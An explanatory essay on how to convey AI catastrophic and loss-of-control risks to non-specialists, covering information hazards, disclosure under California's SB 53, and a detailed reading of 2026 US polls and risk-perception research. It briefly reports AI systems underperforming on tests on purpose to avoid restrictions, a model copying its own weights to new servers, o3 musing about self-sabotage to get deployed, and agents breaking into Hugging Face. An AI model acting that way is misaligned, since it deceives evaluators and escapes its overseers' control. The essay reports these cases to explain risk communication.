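# Communicating AI safety risks to non-specialists when the evidence cannot be shown

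## What has to be conveyed, and why the evidence often cannot be shown

Communicating AI safety risks means telling people outside the field how artificial intelligence has harmed people or might harm them. Someone who warns about fraud with cloned voices can name a victim, play the recording and explain how the trick works. But other warnings concern events that nobody has seen, or tests that a company ran in private, and the speaker has to ask people to believe the warning with little evidence to show them.

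### The harms in question

*Present harms* are identifiable damage that AI already causes, such as deepfakes (synthetic images, video or audio of real people), biased outputs, fraud and false information. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, cites reports from schools that students use "nudify" apps to make pornographic images of their classmates, mostly girls, and share them.

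*Catastrophic risk* is the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of a society or larger, through misuse or through its own actions. The usual example is a model that coaches a novice through making a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out this kind of help. In SB 53 (the text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025)), California's legislature set the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. A speaker with the statute in mind and a listener who pictures the fall of a civilisation mean very different things by the same word.

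*Loss of control* is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. For example, a system might copy itself onto rented servers its developer cannot reach and keep working there. Researchers have seen part of this in the laboratory. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, a model copied what the researchers had presented to it as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers.

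Definitions of loss of control vary widely. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes a policy practitioner who called the term "poorly defined to date", and counts even a chatbot that gets around a guardrail as technically a case. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for situations where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes people passively ceding control, while *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) considers only systems that seek power without anyone having intended it. Under the loosest definition, loss of control has already happened, for instance when, according to OpenAI, its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, but under the strict definition it is still hypothetical.

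*Existential risk*, the extreme case of catastrophic risk, is the risk of human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's future. In the second case, people might survive indefinitely with no say in anything that matters. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) lists the "complete marginalization of humanity" among the possible results of an irreversible loss of control. It also notes that such a loss need not end in extinction or even in catastrophe, which is a good reason to keep the terms separate. According to Bengio and colleagues, some experts find extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

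Non-specialists also distinguish between the present and existential dangers of AI. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Their statistical analysis showed that respondents' ratings of the two kinds of risk did not reflect a single general worry about AI.

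### Who warns and who listens

Developers warn about their own products, and in 2025 twelve companies published or updated documents on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Current and former employees also warn, sometimes against the employer's wishes, and SB 53 extends legal protection to those who do. Academics write reviews and sign letters that campaigners organise. One of these, a 2023 statement that Hoes and Gilardi quote, listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Officials warn in legislation. The preamble to SB 53 cites "concern" that advanced systems could pose catastrophic risks, and lists hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

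The listeners are voters, customers, journalists and legislators, as well as the speaker's own friends and family. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023 and identified four difficulties in making sense of the technology. One was talking about it across groups, with colleagues, friends and family. Listeners also already have ideas about AI. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, asked 25 scholars in the summer of 2020 who tells the public about AI, and the scholars named big technology companies, the popular media and science-fiction authors. ChatGPT has since been released, and hundreds of millions of people have used it or a similar system, but using a chatbot does little to prepare them to judge a claim about what an unreleased model did in a test.

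Many people in this chain hear about a risk and then tell others. A legislator hears a developer's private briefing and warns the public, or a journalist passes on what an employee said. They tend to repeat the conclusion without whatever evidence the first speaker had.

### Four reasons why the evidence is missing

The evidence varies a lot from one harm to the next. Bengio and colleagues call it robust for AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities. For dangers that depend on future capabilities, it consists of modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory. They say this leaves policymakers with an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers can act early and risk entrenching a rule that does not work, or wait for conclusive data and leave society exposed. A lay listener faces a smaller version of the same choice, usually with less information, because evidence can be unavailable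 to them for four different reasons.

**The harm has not happened yet.** No one can show a recording of an AI system that has permanently escaped all human control. Waiting would settle the question, but the proof would come with the damage, and after extinction nobody would be left to persuade. Outside access can reveal early signs of a loss of control, but not an event that has yet to occur. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends tracking some of these signs, such as whether a system can replicate without help or resists being shut down. Listeners still have to follow an argument to judge whether those signs would lead to the feared event.

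**Publishing the evidence would help attackers.** *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) named this problem and defined an *information hazard* as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. People now also use the term for the information itself. Bostrom's first example is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. AI safety tests raise the same problem. To find out whether a model would help someone make a weapon, testers may have to ask it for parts of the work, and the transcript that would convince a sceptic is then also a set of instructions.

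Removing the details from a warning may not make it safe. Bostrom notes that a general idea may be all the guidance a well-prepared person needs, and that drawing attention to one method among many, even a published one, spares an attacker the search. A warning can therefore be hazardous just because it specifies a method. Clumsy suppression can also reveal to an adversary that a secret is worth having. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. He expressly leaves open how common such harms are and how they compare with the benefits of openness, so calling something an information hazard gives a reason for secrecy that still has to be weighed. When evidence is withheld because it is hazardous, a vetted outside evaluator can read the transcript and report on it. Only some of this evidence becomes safe to release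 with time. A software flaw loses most of its danger once everyone has installed the fix, whereas a pathogen's sequence stays dangerous.

**The material is confidential or commercially valuable.** Bengio and colleagues say that developers do not disclose much of what they know about their training data, the safety problems that came up and their models' scores on internal tests. They grant that companies have legitimate reasons, such as protecting intellectual property and the security of the model, but add that secrecy can also hide bad practice, such as using copyrighted data without a licence.

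California's SB 53 shows how far one government has been willing to push AI developers to disclose risks. Its rules apply from 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Under the statute, as AGORA reproduces it, large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model. They may redact anything that would endanger trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the concerns behind the redaction allow, and keep the full version for five years. Their assessments of models used inside the company go to a state office in confidence and are exempt from the public records law. Readers have little means of telling whether a redaction hides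 dangerous information or something embarrassing to the developer. The natural remedy is outside access to the withheld material. Waiting helps only if the developer no longer wants to keep the secret or a law forces its release, and California's first annual summary of safety incidents, due from January 2027, will be anonymised.

**The material is public, but only a specialist can interpret it.** Bengio and colleagues print fragments of the text that OpenAI's o3 model produced during tests before giving its answers. One reads, "Should we purposely sabotage ourselves to get deployed?" Lay readers may take this for a confession or for gibberish. To interpret it, they would need to know that the testers had told the model that a high score might lead them to remove some of its abilities, that the same fragment mentions the possibility of a test, and that researchers disagree about how far such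 text explains what a model does next. They need a specialist to explain the fragment, and have to decide whether to trust that specialist, because neither waiting nor access to the text will help them understand it.

### Vague, unverifiable, unverified, false

People often treat a warning without visible evidence as empty or as a lie, but a warning can lack public evidence and be neither.

- *Vague:* "Our newest model could pose serious dangers to power grids."
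- *Unverifiable:* "Our newest model shut down a replica of a power grid in 9 of 20 attempts. We are keeping the records to ourselves."
- *Not yet verified:* "Our newest model shut down a replica of a power grid in 9 of 20 attempts. The model, the replica and the records are on our website." Nobody outside has repeated the test so far.
- *False:* "Our newest model shut down a replica of a power grid in 19 of 20 attempts." The records show 9.

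A *vague claim* does not state what would happen, by when or how likely it is, so almost any outcome fits it. If the lights stay on for thirty years, the first sentence still has not been shown false, because it used only the word "could". An *unverifiable claim* may be exact, but the audience has no means of checking it when the speaker makes it. This includes a forecast with a date, until the date arrives. A claim that is not yet verified can be checked, but nobody has done so. A claim is false if it does not match the world, whether or not the listener can see that. As long as the records stay locked away, the audience has no more reason to believe the sentence with 9 than the sentence with 19.

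The two problems also have different remedies. Fixing an unverifiable claim requires someone to grant access to the evidence. The speaker can usually fix a vague claim alone, by writing down what he expects and how confident he is, and in most cases this reveals no secrets. Withheld evidence is therefore a poor excuse for vagueness, although the two often occur together. The law also affects them differently. SB 53 forbids developers of the most powerful models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they made the statements in good faith and the statements were reasonable in the circumstances. The claim of 19 would be hard to defend under that rule, but it would be very hard to show that the vague sentence violated it.

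### A cloned voice and a test score

A campaigner who wants to warn about deepfakes can play an audience two recordings, one real and one cloned, and ask which is which. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, people mistook the clone for the real speaker 80% of the time. Many in the audience will guess wrong, and having been fooled themselves, they won't need an expert to explain the danger. But they won't learn from the demonstration how often criminals do this, and reliable statistics are scarce even for harms this visible. Other present harms are harder to demonstrate. An applicant turned down by a biased hiring program sees only one rejection letter, while the bias appears only across thousands of decisions, whose records the employer holds.

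When a developer announces the result of an internal test, the listener has to take on trust that the test took place, that the number is right, and that the developer did not run ten tests and report only the most striking. Even an honest developer may be wrong about what the number means. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that in some experiments models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities when told that a high score would restrict their deployment. Believing a developer who says that tests showed a model to be safe therefore requires the same trust as believing one who says that tests showed it to be dangerous.

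How, then, can a speaker convey a danger he cannot show, and how should a listener judge such a warning?

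## Finding out what the public already fears

Anyone preparing a warning about AI should first find out what the audience already fears. If most listeners think AI could kill everyone, the speaker would waste time persuading them of it. If they mainly fear for their jobs, the speaker will have to explain why they should worry about anything else.

Opinion polls are the obvious place to look. At least seven pollsters questioned Americans about AI between 13 September and 13 October 2026. The polls followed the Hugging Face break-in and the early-September resignation of a researcher at Anthropic, a competing developer, over the danger of human extinction. The results seem to contradict one another because the pollsters asked different questions.

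### Three percentages for the end of humanity

Three of these polls asked Americans whether AI might end humanity. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% feared it might, compared with 63% in a Politico poll reported in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) and 33% in a poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A campaigner could accurately quote the first figure and a sceptic the last.

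The 73% comes from a Quinnipiac survey of 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*. The margin of error was 3.5 points, which is roughly how far chance in selecting respondents could move a result. The pollsters asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Some 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. The question was about people's feelings towards what systems that do not exist yet could potentially do, so a respondent can be concerned without thinking the disaster likely, just as parents are very concerned about many dangers to their children that they know to be rare.

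The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, asking them to judge the risk that AI could one day destroy humanity. According to The Blaze, 17% thought it almost certainly would, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds warned of a moderate risk, but only 26% chose that answer and 37% chose a more serious one. The Blaze stressed how closely left and right agreed, but its figures show that 61% on the right and 72% on the left saw at least a moderate risk.

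Ipsos polled 2,545 adults for ABC News and The Washington Post from 9 to 13 October, drawing them from a panel it recruits by random sampling. Respondents rated several possible consequences of the growth of AI, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. That figure excludes anyone who saw a smaller risk.

Suppose a woman thinks there is a one in ten chance that AI will end humanity. She tells Quinnipiac that she is somewhat concerned, or perhaps very concerned, and tells Public First that the risk is moderate. When Ipsos asks her which risks are high, she compares extinction with hacking, which she thinks is nearly certain, and doesn't rate extinction as high. She would be among the fearful in the headline results of the first two polls but not the third, although her opinion hasn't changed.

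The headlines also differ in which answers they add together. If one leaves out the milder answers, the three polls look like this:

| Poll | What respondents judged | Published figure | Strongest answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | How concerned they were that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% | 38% (very concerned) |
| Politico, in The Blaze | Whether AI could destroy humanity one day | 63% | 37% (almost certain or significant risk) |
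| ABC News, in The Pulse of NH | How high the risk of human extinction is | 33% | 33% (high risk) |

The gap shrinks from 40 points to 5, which is only slightly more than chance could produce in samples of this size. This doesn't prove that the wording and the scale explain the whole difference. Anyone choosing that cutoff has already seen the results, and counting only Politico's top answer would give 17%. The polls also ran up to a month apart, and in between President Trump met the heads of several AI companies and announced that the companies would police themselves. To isolate the effect of the wording, a pollster would have to split one sample at random and ask each half a different question.

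The verb in a poll question may matter as much as the answer scale. In *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, YouGov offered almost the same four answers as Quinnipiac, but asked about concern that "a technology will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Only 41% were very or somewhat concerned. Since AI is a technology, the figure should if anything be higher than Quinnipiac's. It is much lower, most likely because of the word "will". The share falls again when a pollster asks whether extinction is likely. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026, in which 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI.

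None of these questions specifies a time frame. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation repeating and extending an earlier YouGov poll on AI, asked 2,444 Americans about the risk of extinction in 10 years and in 50. This at least separates people who fear for themselves from people who fear for their grandchildren. Without a time frame, a pollster cannot tell the two groups apart, and a speaker warning about the next five years may find that many listeners who seemed convinced were thinking of the next century.

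The figure 73% appears in several polls about AI, but it measures different things. In a Quinnipiac poll, 73% said they were concerned about human survival, and in an ABC News poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. The figure appears twice in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of other countries. In the headline, "serious harm" became "disaster". A listener who hears that 73% of Americans are afraid of AI should ask what they said they were afraid of.

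The best protection against a misleading poll headline is to read the topline, the document in which a pollster prints each question with all its answers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a good example. It gives the full distribution of answers for two surveys of about 1,300 adults each, and breaks them down by party, age and use of AI. Readers can then change which answers count as "worried" and see how the headline figure changes.

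On a cautious reading of the autumn polls, about a third of American adults think extinction by AI is a serious risk, and perhaps another third are uneasy about it but don't consider it a serious risk.

### Extinction beside more familiar harms

Comparing harms within a single poll is safer than comparing them between polls, because a single poll uses one scale for every harm. In the ABC News poll, 73% saw a high risk of hacking, 65% of AI eliminating many jobs, 62% of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 54% of growing economic inequality. Extinction came last, at 33%. YouGov's survey about technology has a similar order, with misinformation at 84%, personal privacy at 83%, children's development at 79%, government surveillance at 76% and the end of the human race at 41%. In both polls, roughly twice as many people worried about the leading everyday harm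 as about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi, whose respondents included Britons, also found much more concern about immediate risks than about existential ones.

Extinction ranked last, but a third of the population still saw a high risk of it, which is a lot of people for something that has never happened. About as many (34%) told the same pollsters that AI had a big chance of making everyday tasks easier, which it already does for people who use it to write routine letters. Views on extinction also differed by party, though less than views on some other risks. Among Democrats, 40% saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 24% of Republicans. That gap was 16 points, while the gap on inequality was 30.

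The list also doesn't divide neatly into present and catastrophic harms. When people rated hacking, some may have thought of criminals with a chatbot and others of OpenAI's runaway agents. And if people could no longer decide anything without AI, they would have lost control of it in the passive sense, which the Singapore Consensus includes in its definition. Few of the 62% who feared this would probably have called it loss of control. A speaker explaining loss of control might do better to start with this fear than with robots.

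**False information.** The highest figure for any single harm from AI is in Verasight's *What worries people about AI* (2026), where 86% were at least somewhat concerned about "misinformation in AI output". Verasight, a survey company, published the page in May 2026 but questioned its 1,519 respondents from 3 to 8 September 2025. Respondents could say they were extremely, very, somewhat or not at all concerned, or unfamiliar with the topic. This scale helps to explain the high figure, because someone who was only mildly interested had to choose "somewhat concerned". 58% of respondents were very or extremely concerned.

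"Misinformation in AI output" also describes only part of the problem. It covers a chatbot that invents a court case, but a faked video of a senator is different because somebody deliberately made and spread it. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,036 adults from 29 July to 10 August 2026, is closer to the second worry and reports that concern about AI's role in spreading misinformation is still elevated. Only 37% of respondents thought it was easy to know whether information is true. A speaker who cites either poll as evidence of concern about deepfakes is overstating what it shows.

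Scripps News and Talker Research asked voters about their experiences with deepfakes rather than their fears. They surveyed 1,000 registered voters on 30 September and 1 October 2026, during a campaign in which one ad showed an AI-generated Senator Jon Ossoff in a beauty salon. Scripps News' *40% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (2026) reports that more than four in ten said they had believed something in a political ad was real and later learned that AI had generated it. Another 30% said they had seen something and could not tell whether it was real.

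The true share could be higher, since voters who fell for a fake and never found out can't report it, or lower, since some voters will have wrongly dismissed real footage as fake. The stated margin of error of 2.2 points is smaller than the roughly 3.1 points that even a perfectly random sample of 1,000 would give, and these respondents had volunteered for an online panel. The figure is best taken as a sign that the experience is common, which is enough for a speaker to ask an audience whether it has happened to them and expect hands to go up.

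**Bias.** Verasight found that 81% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about bias in the training and output of AI models. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI make the final decision on who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or priority for treatment, and between 45% and 54% wanted no AI in those decisions at all. Biased outputs do the most damage in these decisions, but the Rutgers question does not show whether bias is the reason people object. They may also think the AI is stupid, or want a person to hold responsible when it goes wrong.

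Polls about AI and jobs show clearly that answers depend on how the question is worded. Verasight found that 82% were at least somewhat concerned about AI taking jobs from humans. Its *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults published in July, found that 72% expected fewer job opportunities. Seven in ten expected AI to cut jobs in the March release of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which has the same title as the September release. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that 56% of voters told Fox News in April that AI hurts job creation in the United States, while 21% thought it helps.

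The figures are lower when polls ask about people's own households or jobs. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports a June poll in which 53% feared that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work. In the March poll, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that only 30% of employed adults were very or somewhat concerned for their own job. The exception is the Scripps News poll, in which 61% worried about AI's impact on their jobs, but an impact can be milder than dismissal. Most Americans, then, expect AI to take jobs, but most of those in work do not expect to lose their own, so a speaker who opens with unemployment will get agreement from people who do not think the risk applies to them.

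Almost all of these respondents are American, so a speaker in Leeds or Kraków can't assume that people there rank their fears in the same order. Pollsters can compare countries only if they ask the same questions everywhere. Ipsos (2026) did this for Google between 22 September and 10 October 2025, surveying about 21,000 adults online in 21 countries, including roughly a thousand each in Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Translation may still account for some of the differences between countries, because "concerned" does not have an exact equivalent in every language. Google sells AI, which is a reason to look at which questions it paid for as well as at the answers.

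### People misusing AI, or AI acting by itself

AI could cause a catastrophe through human misuse or through its own actions. In September, Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more. 52% were more worried about AI "being used by humans to do harm to humanity", and 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents. 12% had no opinion, and 2% volunteered that neither would do harm.

Respondents had to choose one danger whether they were terrified of both or mildly bothered by both, so the result doesn't show that only a third of Americans fear AI that acts by itself. In the same month, from 16 to 18 September, CBS News and YouGov asked 2,051 adults about each danger separately. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that even more worried about people using them to harm others. People using AI to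 cause harm was therefore the more common fear in both polls.

In a third poll, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September how important it was for the government to pursue various goals on AI. Boston 25 News reported that about eight in ten called it extremely or very important to ensure that AI stays under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said so about promoting innovation, which suggests that respondents distinguished between the goals. Control and jobs ranked about equally in this poll, whereas in the ABC News poll half as many people cited extinction as cited job losses.

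The difference probably arises because the respondents were judging different things. People want fire exits in buildings that they do not expect to burn down, and they can want AI under human control while thinking it unlikely to escape. Few people would object to the phrase "human control", either. A speaker can therefore count on broad agreement that control matters, but should not tell a legislator that eight in ten Americans expect to lose it.

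### Four ways to ask which fear is greatest

The Verasight and ABC News polls had respondents rate each risk separately, which measures concern about every harm but doesn't show which ones people fear most. Expressing concern takes no effort, and respondents can express it about every risk, so the figures cluster near the top. In the Verasight survey, concern about misinformation, jobs and bias is between 81% and 86% for each, with a margin of error of 3.3 points, so we can't tell whether Americans fear bias or unemployment more. A person who had never thought about biased algorithms before the survey may also tick "somewhat concerned" out of politeness.

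A pollster can make people choose between fears by having them pick a few items from a list. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 adult citizens chose up to three likely causes of human extinction between 14 and 16 August 2025. Nuclear war got 55%, climate change 34% and a pandemic 26%. Anyone who thought AI the fourth most likely cause could not record that, however frightening they found it, because they had only three choices. The results also depend on how the pollster divides the list. If "AI" becomes two items, one for misuse and one for machines acting by themselves, the people who would have chosen it may split between them, making both look minor. If the pollster combines privacy, surveillance and fraud into one item, that item will probably rank first.

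A full ranking, in which people put every item in order, also shows which item comes fourth, but it doesn't show how afraid people are. Someone who is very afraid of all five dangers on a list can hand in the same ranking as someone who is worried by none of them. The Quinnipiac choice between misuse and autonomous agents is a ranking with two places. If a hundred people were all very afraid of both dangers, and sixty of them were slightly more afraid of misuse, the published result would be 60 to 40, and a careless reader would conclude that sixty people are relaxed about runaway AI. In long rankings, people also choose the first and last places carefully but fill in the middle with little thought.

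The remaining method is to let people answer in their own words. The reporter who covered the AP-NORC poll in Boston 25 News did this with a few respondents. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, said his biggest concern was people losing their jobs, including him. Then he brought up the film *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody". Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, talked about children, teenagers and privacy. Kelly Opp of Albuquerque feared that people would grow lazy and lose touch with one another.

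Three interviews are too few to measure public opinion, but they show the strengths and weaknesses of open-ended questions. Opp's fear of losing personal connections isn't on the ABC list. Theusch's answer is hard to categorize because it could count under jobs, extinction or loss of control, and a pollster who accepts only the first thing he said would leave out the robots. People also forget to mention what they take for granted. If few respondents bring up extinction unprompted, it may mean that they don't believe in it, or only that nobody had recently reminded them of it.

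The answers a poll offers affect which remedies people choose, as well as which fears they report. The Blaze reports that 48% of Politico's respondents wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% did not know. When Quinnipiac offered four options, including one to slow down, 47% chose that one and only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Many people who favour a pause when the alternative is to continue apparently prefer to slow down when a poll offers that option.

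A speaker with a room of fifty people can use several of these methods in five minutes. It makes sense to begin with the open question, since a list of dangers would suggest answers. He can then read out four or five harms, have people rate each one, and finally ask them to choose one. These people are the audience he is about to address, though they are no more a sample of the public than the three people in the AP story. If many of them rate loss of control as worrying but nobody chooses it, he has learned that they already accept the danger in principle and that his task is to explain why it should come before the others.

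### Worry and salience

A fear that people report to a pollster may have no influence on how they vote or what they talk about. *Salience* is how high an issue ranks among the things people consider important, as distinct from whether they say they worry about it when asked. Jain measured both in the same people. While 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but left AI off their list. That leaves about 2% who expected extinction and listed AI, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected it.

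It seems odd that people who really expected AI to kill everybody would care more about the price of petrol. Jain's title says that these voters "don't care", but the survey shows only that they ranked two other issues higher. Some may think that nothing can be done. Theusch told the AP reporter, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Others may have agreed that extinction was likely but thought of it as a remote event with no bearing on their lives. And some may have picked the gloomy answer because the survey gave them few other ways to show that they were unhappy about AI.

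The 6% could also understate how much AI matters to voters. Someone who fears that AI will take his job may list the economy, and someone who is angry about the power plant behind his house may list energy or the cost of living. In the ABC News poll, 66% opposed new data centres (the warehouses of computers that run AI) in the United States, and 72% opposed one in their own community. ABC News calls data centres a key issue in the midterm elections. AI may well be deciding some people's votes through local data centres, but pollsters who ask people to list issues won't find those concerns under "AI".

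Many people have both hopes and fears about AI. In Verasight's July survey, 61% agreed that they felt anxious about the rise of AI and 48% that they were excited about what it could bring to their lives. These figures add up to 109%, so at least 9% must have agreed with both. In the ABC News poll, 57% called AI bad for society, yet 50% called it good for them personally. University of Wisconsin–Madison researchers (2026) also found that Americans see both risks and benefits, and CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. Someone who enjoys using AI at work but worries about it in the abstract may not put it at the top of a list of national problems.

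Jain's survey predates the public disclosure of the Hugging Face attack and the September warnings. By 20 September, 69% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times. People can follow a story and still worry more about things such as rent, so this result does not show whether the 6% has grown. Only repeated polls that ask the same question can show whether such events have a lasting effect on opinion.

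Salience is often the more useful number for a speaker. If a quarter of voters already expect extinction and do nothing about it, a more frightening description of extinction seems unlikely to move them. They may need a reason to think about the danger this year, or something they could do about it. A legislator will already make this distinction. He knows voters tell pollsters they are concerned about many things, and he will want to know how many would vote against him over this one.

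### What AI researchers put first

At first sight, AI researchers appear far less afraid than the public. In a March 2026 survey, 3% of them named existential risk as their single top worry. Compared with Quinnipiac's 73%, that makes the public seem to be panicking over something that the people who understand the technology hardly think about.

But the two questions were very different. Quinnipiac's respondents could say they were concerned about human survival and anything else, while the researchers could choose only one concern. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction and a 90% chance that AI will flood the world with false information might reasonably choose false information. So might one who thinks extinction is more important but far off. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within the next decade at more than 10%, The Straits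 Times reported. Even someone who accepted those odds would have to decide how to weigh a disaster's size against its likelihood before naming extinction as their top worry.

It would be fairer to compare the researchers with members of the public who also had to choose. The nearest figure is the roughly 2% of voters in Jain's survey who expected extinction and put AI among their top two issues, and on that comparison the gap between researchers and the public disappears. The comparison is still poor, because Jain's voters chose two issues rather than one, and chose from all the issues in American politics. To find out whether researchers and the public disagree, someone would have to ask both groups the same question with the same answer options, once letting them rate each harm separately and once making them choose one.

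Until then, the 3% figure is good evidence against the claim that AI researchers as a group regard extinction as the most pressing problem with their technology. A campaigner who makes that claim in public is likely to meet a sceptic who knows the figure. But the sceptic would be wrong to use it to show that researchers think extinction is impossible, because the survey question was not about whether extinction is possible.

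## Working out why a catastrophic risk is hard to take in

Many voters who think AI is likely to end humanity do not count it among the issues they care about most. Psychologists have several explanations for why people neglect such dangers, but most come from research on floods, road deaths and nuclear power. Campaigners have applied these explanations to AI with very little testing.

### Dread and the unknown

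The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked students, members of the League of Women Voters and the Active Club, and risk experts to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. *Rating the Risks* reports that the experts' scores followed annual deaths so closely that they seemed to equate risk with annual deaths. Lay people's scores followed them only moderately. But the researchers could predict the students' and League members' scores almost perfectly from how much dread a hazard inspired, how likely a mishap was to kill, and how many deaths the raters themselves expected in a normal year and in a disastrous one.

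Students and League members ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk. Almost 40% of respondents expected it to cause more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. An official safety study had estimated 3,300 prompt deaths in the worst credible accident, not counting people who would die later. Raters also scored nuclear power badly on nearly all of nine characteristics, such as whether people face the danger voluntarily and whether they can control it. The researchers reduced these characteristics to two factors, which psychologists now usually call *dread* and *unknown*. In *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic warned that well-meant policies may fail if regulators do not understand how the public judges hazards.

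An AI catastrophe should score high on both factors. It would be new, involuntary and beyond any individual's control, it could kill huge numbers of people at once, and scientists disagree about its odds. Yet it doesn't always come first when people list their fears.

One reason may be that unfamiliarity adds little fear of its own. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) collected ratings of 1,004 hazards. A single component that resembled dread correlated at 0.82 with how risky people found a hazard. The second component explained only slightly more of the ratings than the third, fourth or fifth, and some of the "unknown" scales belonged as much with dread. People can also dread something without thinking it likely, as the polls showed.

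People's everyday use of AI may also make its catastrophic risks harder to take in. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes a consistent pattern across technologies, in which people see the useful ones as safer. People use AI directly for everyday tasks such as writing a speech, which is not true of nuclear reactors. Hussain and his colleagues included "artificial intelligence" among their hazards, but the phrase covers both everyday writing tools and agents that escape human control. To test Slovic's account on AI catastrophe, a researcher would have to add "AI that nobody can switch off" to the list, beside nuclear war.

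### Examples that come to mind

People often judge how frequent or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) showed this in *Availability*, in experiments with 877 participants, and called it the *availability heuristic*. For example, most people think more English words begin with K than have K as their third letter. The opposite is true, but it is easier to think of words by their first letter. The heuristic usually works, since common things are easier to recall, but it fails when something is memorable for another reason.

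*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that people asked to estimate how many Americans die from each of 41 causes thought accidents killed as many people as diseases, which actually killed about 15 times as many. They also thought homicide killed as many people as stroke, which actually killed about 11 times as many. In two newspapers the researchers checked, articles about accidents outnumbered articles about diseases by more than three to one. People's estimates correlated at about 0.70 with the number of deaths the papers reported, although editors may also print what readers already fear.

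No one can remember an AI takeover, so availability could explain why people underrate the risk of one. Slovic and colleagues quote a study of people living on flood plains, who treated the worst recent flood as the worst possible. They also say that availability can make people overrate a danger. A vivid film such as *Jaws* could distort judgements of risk, and merely discussing a remote hazard may make it seem more likely. Leading researchers on recombinant DNA publicly raised the hypothetical danger of new organisms escaping, but soon regretted it when the debate filled with frightening scenarios. The truck driver who told the Associated Press about *Terminator* also had a vivid example in mind. Availability can therefore explain either too little fear of AI or too much, depending on what the listener has watched.

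*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) applies the availability heuristic to AI. It cites the suicide of Adam Raine, which news reports linked to his conversations with a chatbot. Public searches for "AI regulation" had been close to zero until stories of this kind appeared in August 2025. The rise fits the theory, but searches measure curiosity rather than how common people think such deaths are. To test availability, a researcher would have to tell such a story to half of a sample and then ask everyone how often AI causes deaths.

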